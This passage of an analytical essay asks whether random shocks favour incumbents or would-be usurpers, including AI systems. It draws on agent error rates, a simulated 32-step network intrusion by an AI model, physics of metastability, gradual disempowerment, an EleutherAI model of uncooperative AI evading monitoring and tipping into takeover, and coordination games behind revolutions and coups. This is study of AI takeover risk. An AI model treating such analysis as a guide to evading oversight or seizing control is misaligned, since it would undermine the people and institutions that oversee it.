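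Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the model had to multiply its last result by one number from a list and add another. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the problem ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when the problem went on to step 48. Squaring 87% gives a predicted success rate of 76% for all 48 steps, which is higher than the 72% of runs that got even the first half right.

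In a repeat of the experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger gap of 32 percentage points between the first 48 steps of a 48-step problem and the same steps of a 96-step problem. On both models, the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads) on the first model. Two small models doing arithmetic are weak evidence about the best agents, but the results show that a per-step success rate measured on short tasks can overstate the rate on long ones.

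An agent's mistakes can also make it more likely to fail at later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the information they needed, so they only had to carry out a long series of lookups and additions. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, partly because models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In terms of pⁿ, p is not constant, because a single mistake can lower it for the rest of the plan.

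Restarting partway through a long task can reduce errors. When Zhao asked Qwen3-8B to do steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct result of step 24, the error rate dropped back to about that of a short task. This method requires someone to know the correct result of step 24.

### Evidence that agents ignore

Another part of Premise 2 is that nothing repairs a broken step. METR's original paper counts against this, because it attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But agents still miss many chances to recover. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72% contained evidence that the agent was wrong, and the agents mostly ignored it.

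These failures don't fit the idea of noise well, because in most of these runs the agents had the evidence they needed to discover their error. Better judgment would have saved some of the runs even if the agents' predictions had been no better. If developers get agents to take contrary evidence seriously, the recovery rate could rise quickly, and a forecast that treats today's failures as permanent bad luck would then be far too low.

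### A million steps without an error

If a task can be divided into small enough pieces, an unreliable model can carry it out almost perfectly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A small language model correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

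The researchers used a fresh call to the model for each move and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or suspiciously long, which are signs of a confused model. They then kept asking until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree (the worst case), the chance that the right answer first gets ahead by m votes is

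1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m).

If the model is right 99% of the time, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Each extra vote of margin cuts the error rate per move about a hundredfold, so the number of votes needed per move grows slowly even when the number of steps grows enormously. Von Neumann's repeated majority votes work for the same reason.

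The result shows that a million-step plan can succeed even when each step is slightly unreliable. But the Tower of Hanoi is about as favorable a case as one could design. A simple rule gives the right move in every position, so the model only has to apply it. The model always has the disks' exact positions. The puzzle doesn't change while the model collects votes, and a wrong answer can be rejected before any disk is moved. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

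### A simulated attack on a network

Cybersecurity tests are closer to a real contest. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average.

These scores allow a rough test of pⁿ. If the steps are independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of completing all 32 implies a 96.3% chance at each, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. The average number of steps completed before the first failure should then be

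p + p² + … + p³² ≈ 18.

The ten runs completed an average of 22 steps. Since three runs completed all 32, the other seven must have reached about step 18 on average, whereas the formula predicts about step 12. The failed runs therefore tended to fail later than they would under a constant risk, perhaps because one or two of the later steps were especially hard. If some runs had been hopeless from the start, failures would have tended to come earlier than predicted. But luck alone could produce a gap this large in roughly one out of every twenty sets of ten runs, so the test hardly rules out a constant risk.

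A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed the chain in 6 of 10 runs, which implies a 98.4% chance of success at each step. On these figures, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubled the chance of completing the attack. Ten runs of each version are too few to be sure that the later one is better.

The network had no active defenders, so an agent could fail at a step without setting off a response. If a defender had an independent 2% chance of catching the attacker and ending the attack at each step, the later version's chance of completing the chain would fall from 60% to 31%. With a 5% chance, it would fall to about 12%. Defenders who changed their plans could also make the remaining steps harder, even if they never found the intruder.

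METR's tests similarly leave out exposure. Every run starts from the same position, so an agent's failed run doesn't affect its next one, and d is zero in the formula for repeated attempts. When a would-be usurper fails, however, the police may seize its computers. The tests also seldom include the kind of irreversible step that would decide a coup. An agent that completes half of all 16-hour programming tasks may have reached that rate partly by correcting its mistakes, which it couldn't do at such a step.

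Institutions that react are harder to simulate than a single defender. A bank may freeze a suspicious account, a court may suspend a decree and a ministry may start asking for signatures on paper. Each reaction can add steps to the challenger's plan after it has begun. METR can't measure this by timing people on fixed tasks, since the length of the task would depend on how the institutions responded. Leaving out these reactions doesn't always overstate the challenger's chances, because institutions can also react slowly, misread a warning or shut down something they need. None of these tests measures how often defenders fail partway through their own chain of steps.

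## Whether existing structures keep running through shocks

Premise 3 of the asymmetry claim is that existing structures keep running without effort comparable to the challenger's. In the tennis club, the chair can win by doing nothing, but only because other people mow the grass, collect the subscriptions and renew the lease on the courts. If they all stopped, the club would soon close. Power grids, payment systems and governments also depend on people who constantly repair and replace things, so the defender also relies on steps that can fail.

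### The work of staying in place

The physician Richard Cook points out in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain flaws and normally run in a partly broken state. Built-in safeguards and the people who operate the system stop most small failures before they become large ones. The flaws keep changing because new technology, new working arrangements and even attempts to remove old flaws introduce others.

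The speed of recovery can matter more than the number of faults, as it can with an AI agent's errors. Suppose a control room depends on a computer that runs for a year, on average, before breaking down. If a repair takes a day, the computer is down about 0.3% of the time, and if there is an independent spare, both are down together for about four minutes a year. If a repair takes a month because the technicians have left, both are down for about two days a year, nearly 800 times as long, even though the machines are as reliable as before.

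Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that incumbents can stay in power without effort. A government employs far more people to keep itself going than any conspiracy could recruit, but their work is mostly routine. If the clerks miss a payday, they can pay everyone the next morning, and nobody has to hide the mistake from an enemy. Some of a challenger's steps are irreversible, so the challenger can't retry them if they fail. A better version of premise 3 is that defenders can repair most of their failures, as long as the failures don't happen faster than the defenders can repair them.

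### A ball in a valley

Physicists call a system *metastable* if it is stable against small shocks but not against a large enough one. An example is a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a deeper valley beyond the ridge. Small random kicks push the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. Eventually a chance run of kicks carries it over the ridge, and it settles in the deeper valley.

The average time until the ball escapes follows a formula named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers:

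E[τ] ≈ C × exp(H/ε).

Here H is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, ε is the strength of the noise, and C depends on how sharply the ground curves at the bottom of the valley and the top of the ridge. The formula holds when the noise is weak compared with the ridge's height. According to Berglund's *Kramers' law* (2011), chemists used an early version to explain reaction speeds, but mathematicians fully proved the general form only in 2004.

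If H/ε is 10, the exponential is about 22,000. Doubling ε lowers the ratio to 5 and the exponential to about 150, which makes the wait about 150 times shorter. If C is one day, the average wait drops from 60 years to five months. Halving the height of the ridge has the same effect. Because ε measures the variance of the kicks, doubling their typical size quadruples ε and makes the wait about 1,800 times shorter.

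A defender in this position is safe across a wide range of noise levels, but a fairly small increase beyond that range puts it in serious danger. Someone who misjudges the ratio by a factor of two could mistake an arrangement that will last for months for one that will last for decades. A long quiet period is also little reassurance. Berglund cites a theorem that the ball's hazard rate is constant when the noise is weak, so its chance of escaping tomorrow is the same whether it arrived last week or a century ago.

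*Escape Routes, Weak Links, and Desynchronization in Fluctuation-driven Networks* (Schäfer, Matthiae and colleagues, 2016) applies the same formula to power grids, where all the generators have to turn in step. Gusts of wind and passing clouds make the renewable supply fluctuate, and a bad enough run of fluctuations can knock a generator out of step. For a single generator, the wait predicted by the formula closely matched the average over 2,000 simulated escapes at each noise level. Heavier loads lowered the ridge and made the wait much shorter.

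When two generators were connected to the grid by lines of different capacity, the weaker line largely determined how long the system lasted, and strengthening the other one hardly helped. In a model grid with four generators and eight consumers, four lines were the most likely to overload first, but they weren't always the ones carrying the heaviest loads. A defender who reinforces the parts under the most obvious strain may therefore leave the likeliest point of failure unprotected.

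Kramers assumed many small kicks whose sizes follow a bell curve. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends his result to kicks from a fast chaotic process, such as weather acting on the slow circulation of the Atlantic. Rare but enormous kicks change the result much more. When Chechkin, Sliusarenko and colleagues simulated them in *Barrier crossing driven by Lévy noise*, the wait was roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving the noise only doubled it. *The first passage problem for stable linear delay equations* (2019) gives the reason: a single huge jump carries the ball across the whole width of the valley, so it doesn't have to climb. A high ridge therefore gives little protection against such shocks.

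### What the valley leaves out

People can learn from a shock and strengthen an institution afterward, which the picture of a ball held in place by a ridge leaves out. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and these left the market better protected against another crash of the same kind.

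People can also move the valley by reforming the institution. A monarchy that grants a parliament may survive a crisis that would have ended it, although the monarch then has less control. Neglect lowers the ridge, as when a ministry stops training engineers and becomes a little more vulnerable every year without any visible event. Nobody has measured the barrier height H or the noise strength ε for a government, so Kramers' formula can't predict when one will fall. It does show that the danger can rise sharply when shocks get stronger or repairs get worse.

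### How one failure spreads

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems would break down however carefully people ran them, because they have two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and may not understand at the time. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little slack or time to step in. When a system has both properties, several trivial faults can combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the design, even if they are rare.

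Perrow argued that adding safeguards doesn't always help, because each one makes the system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, he concluded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some systems with the potential for catastrophe are too dangerous to exist.

In a tightly coupled system such as a power grid, a small failure can become a large one. When a line fails, its current moves to the other lines, which may then overload and fail as well. Suppose ten identical lines share a load equally, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in a storm. If the lines are normally 75% full, the grid can lose any two, but losing a third overloads the rest. The chance of a total blackout is about 1%. If equally reliable lines are kept 95% full to save money, losing just one overloads the rest, and the chance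 of a total blackout is 40%.

*Synchronization dynamics on the EU and US power grids* (Ódor, Deng and colleagues, 2022) simulates cascading failures on models of real high-voltage networks. Near the point where the American grid barely stays synchronized, the sizes of the cascades followed a power law. Its exponent was between 1.4 and 2.1, which agrees with records of actual blackouts. With exponents in that range, blackouts above a given size are only about 2.5 to 13 times as common as blackouts above ten times that size. Under a bell curve, the larger ones would practically never happen. If the shocks that reach governments have a similar distribution, we can infer little about the worst future shock from a long record of small ones.

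Cascades don't make every large system fragile, though. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply to Perrow from safety researchers at MIT, points out that designers can often get the same basic service from a simpler system with more slack. They can also put lifeboats on a ship without foreseeing every way it could sink. Ódor and colleagues found that under some conditions their grids became more stable after a cascade, much as grids do when operators deliberately split them into separate islands.

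### Shocks that institutions have survived

Surviving shocks, like surviving plots, is evidence of strength, but only against the kinds already faced. Suppose an observer thinks a central bank is equally likely to be fragile, with an average life of 20 years, or sturdy, with an average life of 500. If it then lasts a century, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50% to over 99%. The bank's actual risk of collapse per year can still be constant, as in Kramers' formula. But we can't infer from its survival how sturdy institutions are in general, because the ones that collapsed are no longer around to be counted.

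Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI mainly by investing in resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient system changes after a shock but keeps its core functions. Their proposals include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, building early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. They object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because many services would then rely on the same few models and share their flaws. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

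They admit that their proposals to release models openly and encourage competition could backfire. These measures would spread the means of defense if AI is an ordinary technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Their case also gives only limited support to premise 3, because resilience has to be built in advance, and an institution that would survive a shock after ten years of investment may not survive it now.

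In November 2026 a series of failures gave a partial test. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, describe what went wrong:

- On November 11 a global outage interrupted Microsoft's email and other workplace tools. The company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.
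- On November 13 a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On November 16 a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On November 17 Apple and the hotel company Marriott had outages, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network that it uses for classified messages.

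The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked or came from a cyberattack. In several cases the trouble seems to have started with maintenance. The director of national intelligence said the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after staff patched security flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. These cases fit Cook's warning that repairs introduce new flaws and Perrow's warning that safeguards do too.

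The outages grounded planes and left customers waiting for their money, yet the same people were in charge when the systems came back. This supports premise 3 for failures that last hours or days and leave the staff able to work. It is weak evidence about a month without electricity, or about an opponent who keeps breaking things while engineers try to fix them.

### Who gains from a collapse

Even a shock that destroys the status quo doesn't put any particular challenger in control. If the burst pipes at the tennis club force the chair to resign, the member who wanted the job still might not get it, because the vice chair may take over or the club may merge with a richer one. Similarly, a ball that leaves its valley usually goes over the lowest part of the ridge, whatever lies on the other side.

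Suppose a government has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and five groups are equally likely to take over if it does. Over 50 years the government has a 64% chance of falling, but each group has only a 13% chance of being the first successor. If the shock that brings down the government also destroys one particular group half the time, that group's chance drops to about 6%. In this example, noise greatly harms the defender without greatly helping any one challenger. The asymmetry claim compares only two sides, so it leaves out the large share of outcomes in which both lose.

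A collapse is most useful to a group that is already organized and doesn't depend on what has broken. Army officers with their own fuel, radios and chain of command may be able to act when a civilian ministry can't. An AI would be weaker if the grid failed, because it needs electricity, working data centers and people or machines to repair them. It would do better in a crisis that damaged the government but left the data centers running. Officials who had lost half their staff might then hand the AI their work because nothing else could do it in time.

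Control can also change hands while existing structures keep running. For example, a regime can fall because people stop expecting one another to obey it. And control can be lost without anyone trying to take it.

### Losing control while everything runs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society through small improvements in AI, without a secret plan or a coordinated bid for power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

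If AI could do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, institutions would depend less on people. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs that might disappear, so employers would rely on AI even sooner. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would need its citizens' consent less. People might stay rich but decide less and less or, in a worse case, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until many couldn't afford basic necessities.

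Governments could try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues think the pressures in one area would spread to the others. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. In the past, even cruel governments needed human soldiers and workers, which limited how badly they could treat people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove that limit.

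On this account, premise 3 can be entirely true and people can still lose. Banks, ministries and factories keep running through every shock, but human influence over them declines. As in Sotala's gradual scenario, there is no failed attempt to alert people and no long plan for chance to disrupt. Chance might delay a trend like this, but not forever. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make falls by one percentage point a year on average, and random events move it up or down by three points in a typical year. For the first nine years, the typical effect of chance is larger than that of the trend. After 36 years, the trend has lowered the share by 36 points, while the typical effect of chance is 18 points.

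A decline in human influence could also combine with a sudden shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which many minor disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the picture of the valley, these disruptions wear down the ridge until an ordinary kick can push society over it. The final event would look like very bad luck, although most of the damage would have happened earlier.

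*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. Building better AI takes chip factories, power stations, investors and customers, and a society in which millions of people were losing their incomes might not supply all of these reliably. Noise could help people by interrupting AI progress long enough for them to react, but only if they use that time. A crisis could just as easily make them depend on AI more.

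Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with an earlier step in the argument. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organizations change slowly and mistakes in fields like medicine can do serious harm. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

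Those usage figures are more than two years old, and slow change doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. It does give people time to correct mistakes, but the disagreement is about whether they will still have the means to do so. Voters can stop the trend if they tax AI companies and share out the proceeds before losing their leverage, but extra decades may not help much if that leverage shrinks faster than they notice. Nobody has measured whether it is shrinking that fast. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this but don't estimate how likely it is.

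### A small change that tips the outcome

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, uses a mathematical model to try to quantify one part of this problem. It considers the work that AI systems do to build later AI systems. Some of this work is cooperative, meaning it helps people oversee and correct the next generation. The rest is uncooperative and makes the next generation harder to oversee. Cooperative developers produce some uncooperative work by accident, called leakage in the model, and uncooperative work also reproduces itself.

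People and cooperative AI build up a stock of monitoring, m. Uncooperative AI adds to a stock of evasion, e, which also grows simply because AI systems become more complicated. The share of uncooperative behavior that the monitoring covers is

O = m/(m + e).

Developers can fix only what they have observed, and fixing takes time. Suppose they have fixed a fraction f of the problem, and that without those fixes each unit of uncooperative work would produce k times as much of its own kind as a unit of cooperative work does. If we ignore leakage, the uncooperative share grows roughly when (1 − f)k is greater than 1. With f at 20%, k has to exceed 1.25. The model can tip because a growing uncooperative share adds to evasion, which lowers f and therefore the k needed for further growth.

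In the central case, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. The group also ran the model many times with different plausible values, and 35% of the runs ended well. Halving the leakage or tripling the monitoring effort would keep the share below 10% in the central case. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* reports that making uncooperative work 3–4% better at reproducing itself leads to a full takeover.

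EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a guide for general readers, summarizes this as "small perturbations tip into a full takeover". That phrase could mislead anyone interested in noise, because the perturbation is a lasting change in one of the model's constants, not a temporary shock. In the central case, changing only the initial uncooperative share makes no difference in the long run, because the model returns to the same path. So in the main version of the model, a brief accident seems to matter much less than a slight but permanent advantage.

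Variation among the uncooperative systems, by contrast, can help the challenger's side, because selection keeps those that happen to spread well and discards the others. EleutherAI warns that the risk of takeover can be much higher if some of these systems are much better than others at passing on their traits, or if this ability fluctuates. Suppose one strain shrinks by 10% in each generation and another, equally common at first, grows by 10%. Their average growth rate is zero, but after 50 generations the first has almost vanished and the second is 117 times its original size.

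The author doesn't put much weight on the model's predictions, and its assumptions leave a lot of room for doubt. It assumes that all misbehavior can reproduce itself, although the author says that almost none does so today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The model also holds the human workforce, the leakage rate and government policy constant, so nobody responds to the danger by slowing down or spending more on safety. It is least reliable when the uncooperative share is large, which is when a takeover would happen.

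Commenters on the author's post also pointed out that a yearly rise in reported misbehavior could mean that the AI systems are getting worse, that inspectors are catching more of what was always there, or that inspectors are raising more false alarms. EleutherAI proposes testing old AI systems again with new methods, which would help separate the first two explanations. Even then, reassuring results would prove little, because for every run of the model that ended well, there was one that ended badly in which observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good run's throughout.

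## Institutions that depend on expected compliance

In the tennis club, the chair can spend money and call meetings only because the treasurer signs his checks and the secretary sends out his letters. Each complies partly because the other does. If the secretary alone began taking instructions from someone else, she would lose her post, but if she, the treasurer and most of the members did so at the same time, the chair could do nothing about it.

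Many institutions depend on people expecting each other to comply. A shopkeeper accepts banknotes because she expects her suppliers to accept them, and a soldier obeys partly because he expects other soldiers to arrest him if he doesn't. These expectations support premise 3 of the asymmetry claim because they maintain themselves. Anyone who deviates alone is worse off and returns to the usual behavior, so small disturbances die out without any repair. But once enough people stop complying, everyone else has a reason to stop too, which makes these institutions metastable, much like the ball in its valley.

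### Hidden opposition

According to the economist Timur Kuran (1989), people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. He calls this preference falsification. A government that looks unshakeable can therefore lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size, even if trivial events caused the rise. Kuran uses this to explain why the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution surprised the world. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he recalls Lenin telling an audience, only weeks before the February Revolution, that he would never see the great revolution.

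A small event can set off a large protest. In a hypothetical town of ten people, one resident will protest alone. Two others will join once they see two people protesting, a fourth once she sees three, a fifth once he sees four, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth never protests. On most days, one person protests and nobody joins him. Then a policeman insults one of the two residents who were waiting for two protesters, and she decides that one is enough. When she joins, the other resident who was waiting for two does too, and the rest follow in turn until nine people are protesting by evening. A spy counting protesters the day before would have seen only one, just as he would have in a town where everyone else was loyal.

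Kuran's best-known case is Eastern Europe in 1989. He argues that people there hid their opposition and so misled everyone, including themselves, about an uprising's chances of success. In Leipzig, crowds gathered on Mondays, and each large turnout showed people who had stayed home how many others were willing to come. On November 9 an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told reporters that new rules allowing travel to the West took effect immediately. Crowds went to the crossings in Berlin, and guards who had no orders for this eventually let them through. The same mistake ten years earlier would probably have caused only brief confusion.

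Chance clearly hurt the defenders in Berlin, but hidden opposition protects a government until people reveal it. A resident who sees one protester concludes that the cause is hopeless, even if nearly everyone in town privately agrees with the protester. Kuran's theory is hard to test in advance, because nobody can observe the preferences that people hide. After a government falls, people have a reason to exaggerate how much they had opposed it.

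### The regime-change game

Economists study these situations with a *regime-change game*, a model in which a regime falls only if enough people attack it at once. "Attacking" might mean joining a protest, disobeying an order or withdrawing money from a bank. Many people each decide separately whether to attack. An attacker loses t, a number between 0 and 1, whether or not the regime falls, and receives 1 if it does. Anyone who doesn't attack gets 0. The regime falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ, the regime's strength.

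A regime whose strength θ is zero or less falls even if nobody attacks, and one whose strength is above 1 survives even if everybody does. In between, if everyone knows θ, the regime can fall or survive, depending on what people expect each other to do. If each person expects all the others to attack, attacking earns 1 − t, so they all attack and the regime falls. If each expects the others to stay at home, a lone attacker would lose t, so they all stay at home and the regime survives.

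Now suppose that nobody knows θ exactly, and each person's only information about the regime is a private estimate with a small random error. This removes one of the two outcomes. People whose estimate is well below zero attack whatever they expect others to do. Someone with a slightly higher estimate knows that many people have lower estimates and will attack, which is enough to topple such a weak regime, so she attacks too. The same reasoning then applies to people with slightly higher estimates. Similar reasoning works downward from people who think the regime is too strong to fall. The two lines of reasoning meet at a cutoff, below which people attack and above which they don't.

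To find the cutoff, consider the marginal attacker, whose estimate lies exactly on it. Everyone with a lower estimate than hers will attack. But she doesn't know whether her own error was high or low, so her estimate is equally likely to be the lowest of all, the highest or anywhere in between. For her, every turnout from 0 to 100% is therefore equally likely. The regime falls if turnout is at least θ, which has a probability of 1 − θ. She is indifferent when that probability equals the cost of attacking:

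1 − θ = t, so θ* = 1 − t.

Because the errors are small, nearly everyone attacks if the regime's strength is below 1 − t, and nearly everyone stays at home otherwise. If attacking costs 80% of what success is worth, regimes with a strength below 0.2 fall, and if it costs 20%, those below 0.8 do.

| Strength of the regime | Everyone knows θ | Slightly noisy private estimates | Private estimates and a clear public signal |
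|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| From 0 to 1 − t | Either | Falls | Either |
| From 1 − t to 1 | Either | Survives | Either |
| Above 1 | Survives | Survives | Survives |

With noise in private estimates, the stronger vulnerable regimes thus survive and the weaker ones fall. If every strength θ between 0 and 1 is equally common, and a vulnerable regime is equally likely to survive or fall when everyone knows θ, then half of these regimes fall without noise. With noise, a share 1 − t of them fall, where t is the cost of attacking as a fraction of what success is worth. Noise therefore helps defenders on balance only if t is more than one half, so it helps governments that punish rebels harshly and may hurt lenient ones.

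People in real crises may not reason this way. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) note in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* that laboratory tests have given the theory only limited support. In one experiment they cite, behavior better fit a model in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. In principle, nobody needs to follow the whole chain of reasoning. People will act as the theory predicts if they treat every turnout as equally likely and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

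### What everyone can see

A clear public signal makes both outcomes possible again. If the whole country hears the same broadcast about a lost battle, and everyone knows that everyone else heard it, the marginal attacker no longer thinks every turnout is equally likely. People go out if they expect the news to bring others out, and stay home if they expect others to ignore it. The outcome can then depend on accidents that could favor either side, such as who speaks first or whether rain keeps the square empty.

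Private messages are a poor substitute. If one plotter sends another a time for the uprising, he can't be sure that the message arrived. She can confirm, but then she doesn't know whether he received the confirmation. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be sure it arrived.

*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) uses the regime-change game to help explain why capitalism has outlived so many predictions of its end. City squares, single-channel television and the Friday prayer networks of the Iranian Revolution gave people public signals, but with personalized news feeds nobody knows what other people are seeing. Ova concludes that the feeds have moved modern societies into the case of private signals, where the whole range of vulnerable regimes "goes quiet". This overstates the result, because regimes with a strength below 1 − t, where t is the cost, are certain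 to fall in that case. They make up half of the range at Ova's illustrative cost of 0.5.

Ova acknowledges that the evidence on social media is mixed too. The spread of social media increased protest in Russia, and mobile phone coverage increased protest during economic downturns in Africa. Ova replies that connection makes it easier to learn that others are acting, while personalized feeds remove what everyone sees in common, and that only data can show which effect is larger. Ova also concedes that the simple game has only one round. When people can try again, they learn from failed attacks, and several outcomes can become possible again without any broadcast.

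*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019) shows that both outcomes become possible again, even without a public signal, if people have good enough private information about what others are doing. In its simplest example, each person estimates the attackers' margin, which is the share attacking minus the share needed. Both outcomes are possible for some regimes if the typical error is less than about 40 percentage points. People may be able to estimate the margin that accurately by looking out of the window. Grafenhofer and Kuhle suggest that this is why banks traditionally have large lobbies, which keep queues off the street, and why governments facing unrest impose curfews and restrict the internet.

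Defenders can also remove the reason to join a bank run by insuring deposits, so that depositors get their money back even if everyone else withdraws. In the American banking panic of 1930–33, Ova counts 816 days from the first systemic failures to a guarantee for the whole system. The same step took 18 days in 2008 and two in 2023. But depositors can now withdraw much faster too, and advanced economies have had more banking crises since 1973 than in the decades before.

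*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) describes an official who says nothing as long as people comply, but promises to release information if too many desert. The official designs this information so that it will probably raise confidence a little and has only a small chance of lowering it. Since people expect such news to bring deserters back, they have no reason to leave, and in the main version of the model the official never has to release anything. This works only if people believe the promise, and if complying would be best in some possible state of the world whatever others did. A discredited government may be unable to meet either condition.

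People have announced the final crisis of capitalism at least fifteen times since 1848, by Ova's count, and it has survived every time. If the crises were independent and equally dangerous, that record would be compatible with up to an 18% chance of collapse in each.

### Conventions and random deviations

In the games so far, people misjudge the regime but then do what seems best. People also sometimes deviate at random, by mistake, out of curiosity or on principle. In 1993 the economists Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, worked out how such deviations affect a convention in the long run.

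Suppose ten traders all use an old coin, although a new one is available. In each round, they prefer the coin that best suits what the others did in the last round, which is the new coin if at least four of the ten used it. Each trader also has a small, independent chance of using the other coin instead. If one or two traders deviate, everyone goes back to the old coin in the next round, but if four deviate in the same round, the whole market switches to the new one.

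If each trader deviates 5% of the time, four or more deviate in the same round about once every 970 rounds. At 10%, this happens about once every 78 rounds. Returning to the old coin requires at least seven of the ten to deviate at once, which takes about 12 million rounds on average at a 5% deviation rate and about 110,000 at 10%. At either rate, the market uses the new coin more than 99.9% of the time in the long run, even though the old one came first.

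Economists call a convention *stochastically stable* if a group spends nearly all its time in it when random deviations are rare. Of two conventions like these, the stochastically stable one is the less risky to follow, meaning the better choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to follow either. The regime-change game gives a similar result, because the marginal attacker also chooses what is best when she has no idea how many others will attack. Neither kind of noise favors an arrangement for having come first. If noise protects a government in these models, it is because obeying is less risky than rebelling.

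But change can take a very long time. If a market of a hundred traders tips only when forty deviate in the same round, and each deviates independently 10% of the time, the average wait is hundreds of trillions of rounds. A large institution would last almost indefinitely if its members deviated independently. Change comes much sooner if people respond only to their neighbors, because a small cluster can switch and the change can then spread. It also comes sooner if something makes many people deviate at once, such as a lost war or an unpaid army. The danger to a defender therefore depends heavily on whether deviations have a common cause, as with failures of spare routes and safeguards.

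### Coups as coordination games

A coup is the closest historical case to a small group seizing a state. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination games within the armed forces. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh rejects the views that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Officers want to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

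The plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined. Traditionally they seize the main radio station, because every garrison then hears the same message at the same time and knows that the others have heard it. Singh finds that the appearance of impending victory often has more influence than the actual situation.

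Singh draws his evidence mainly from Ghana's many coups and from the August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union. The Soviet plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, so they should have won easily if coups were battles. But they left Boris Yeltsin free to denounce them in public, and within three days they had lost. Singh also finds that coups led by top officers, middle ranks and ordinary soldiers have different odds of success. One likely reason is that a general who claims broad support is usually more credible than a corporal who does.

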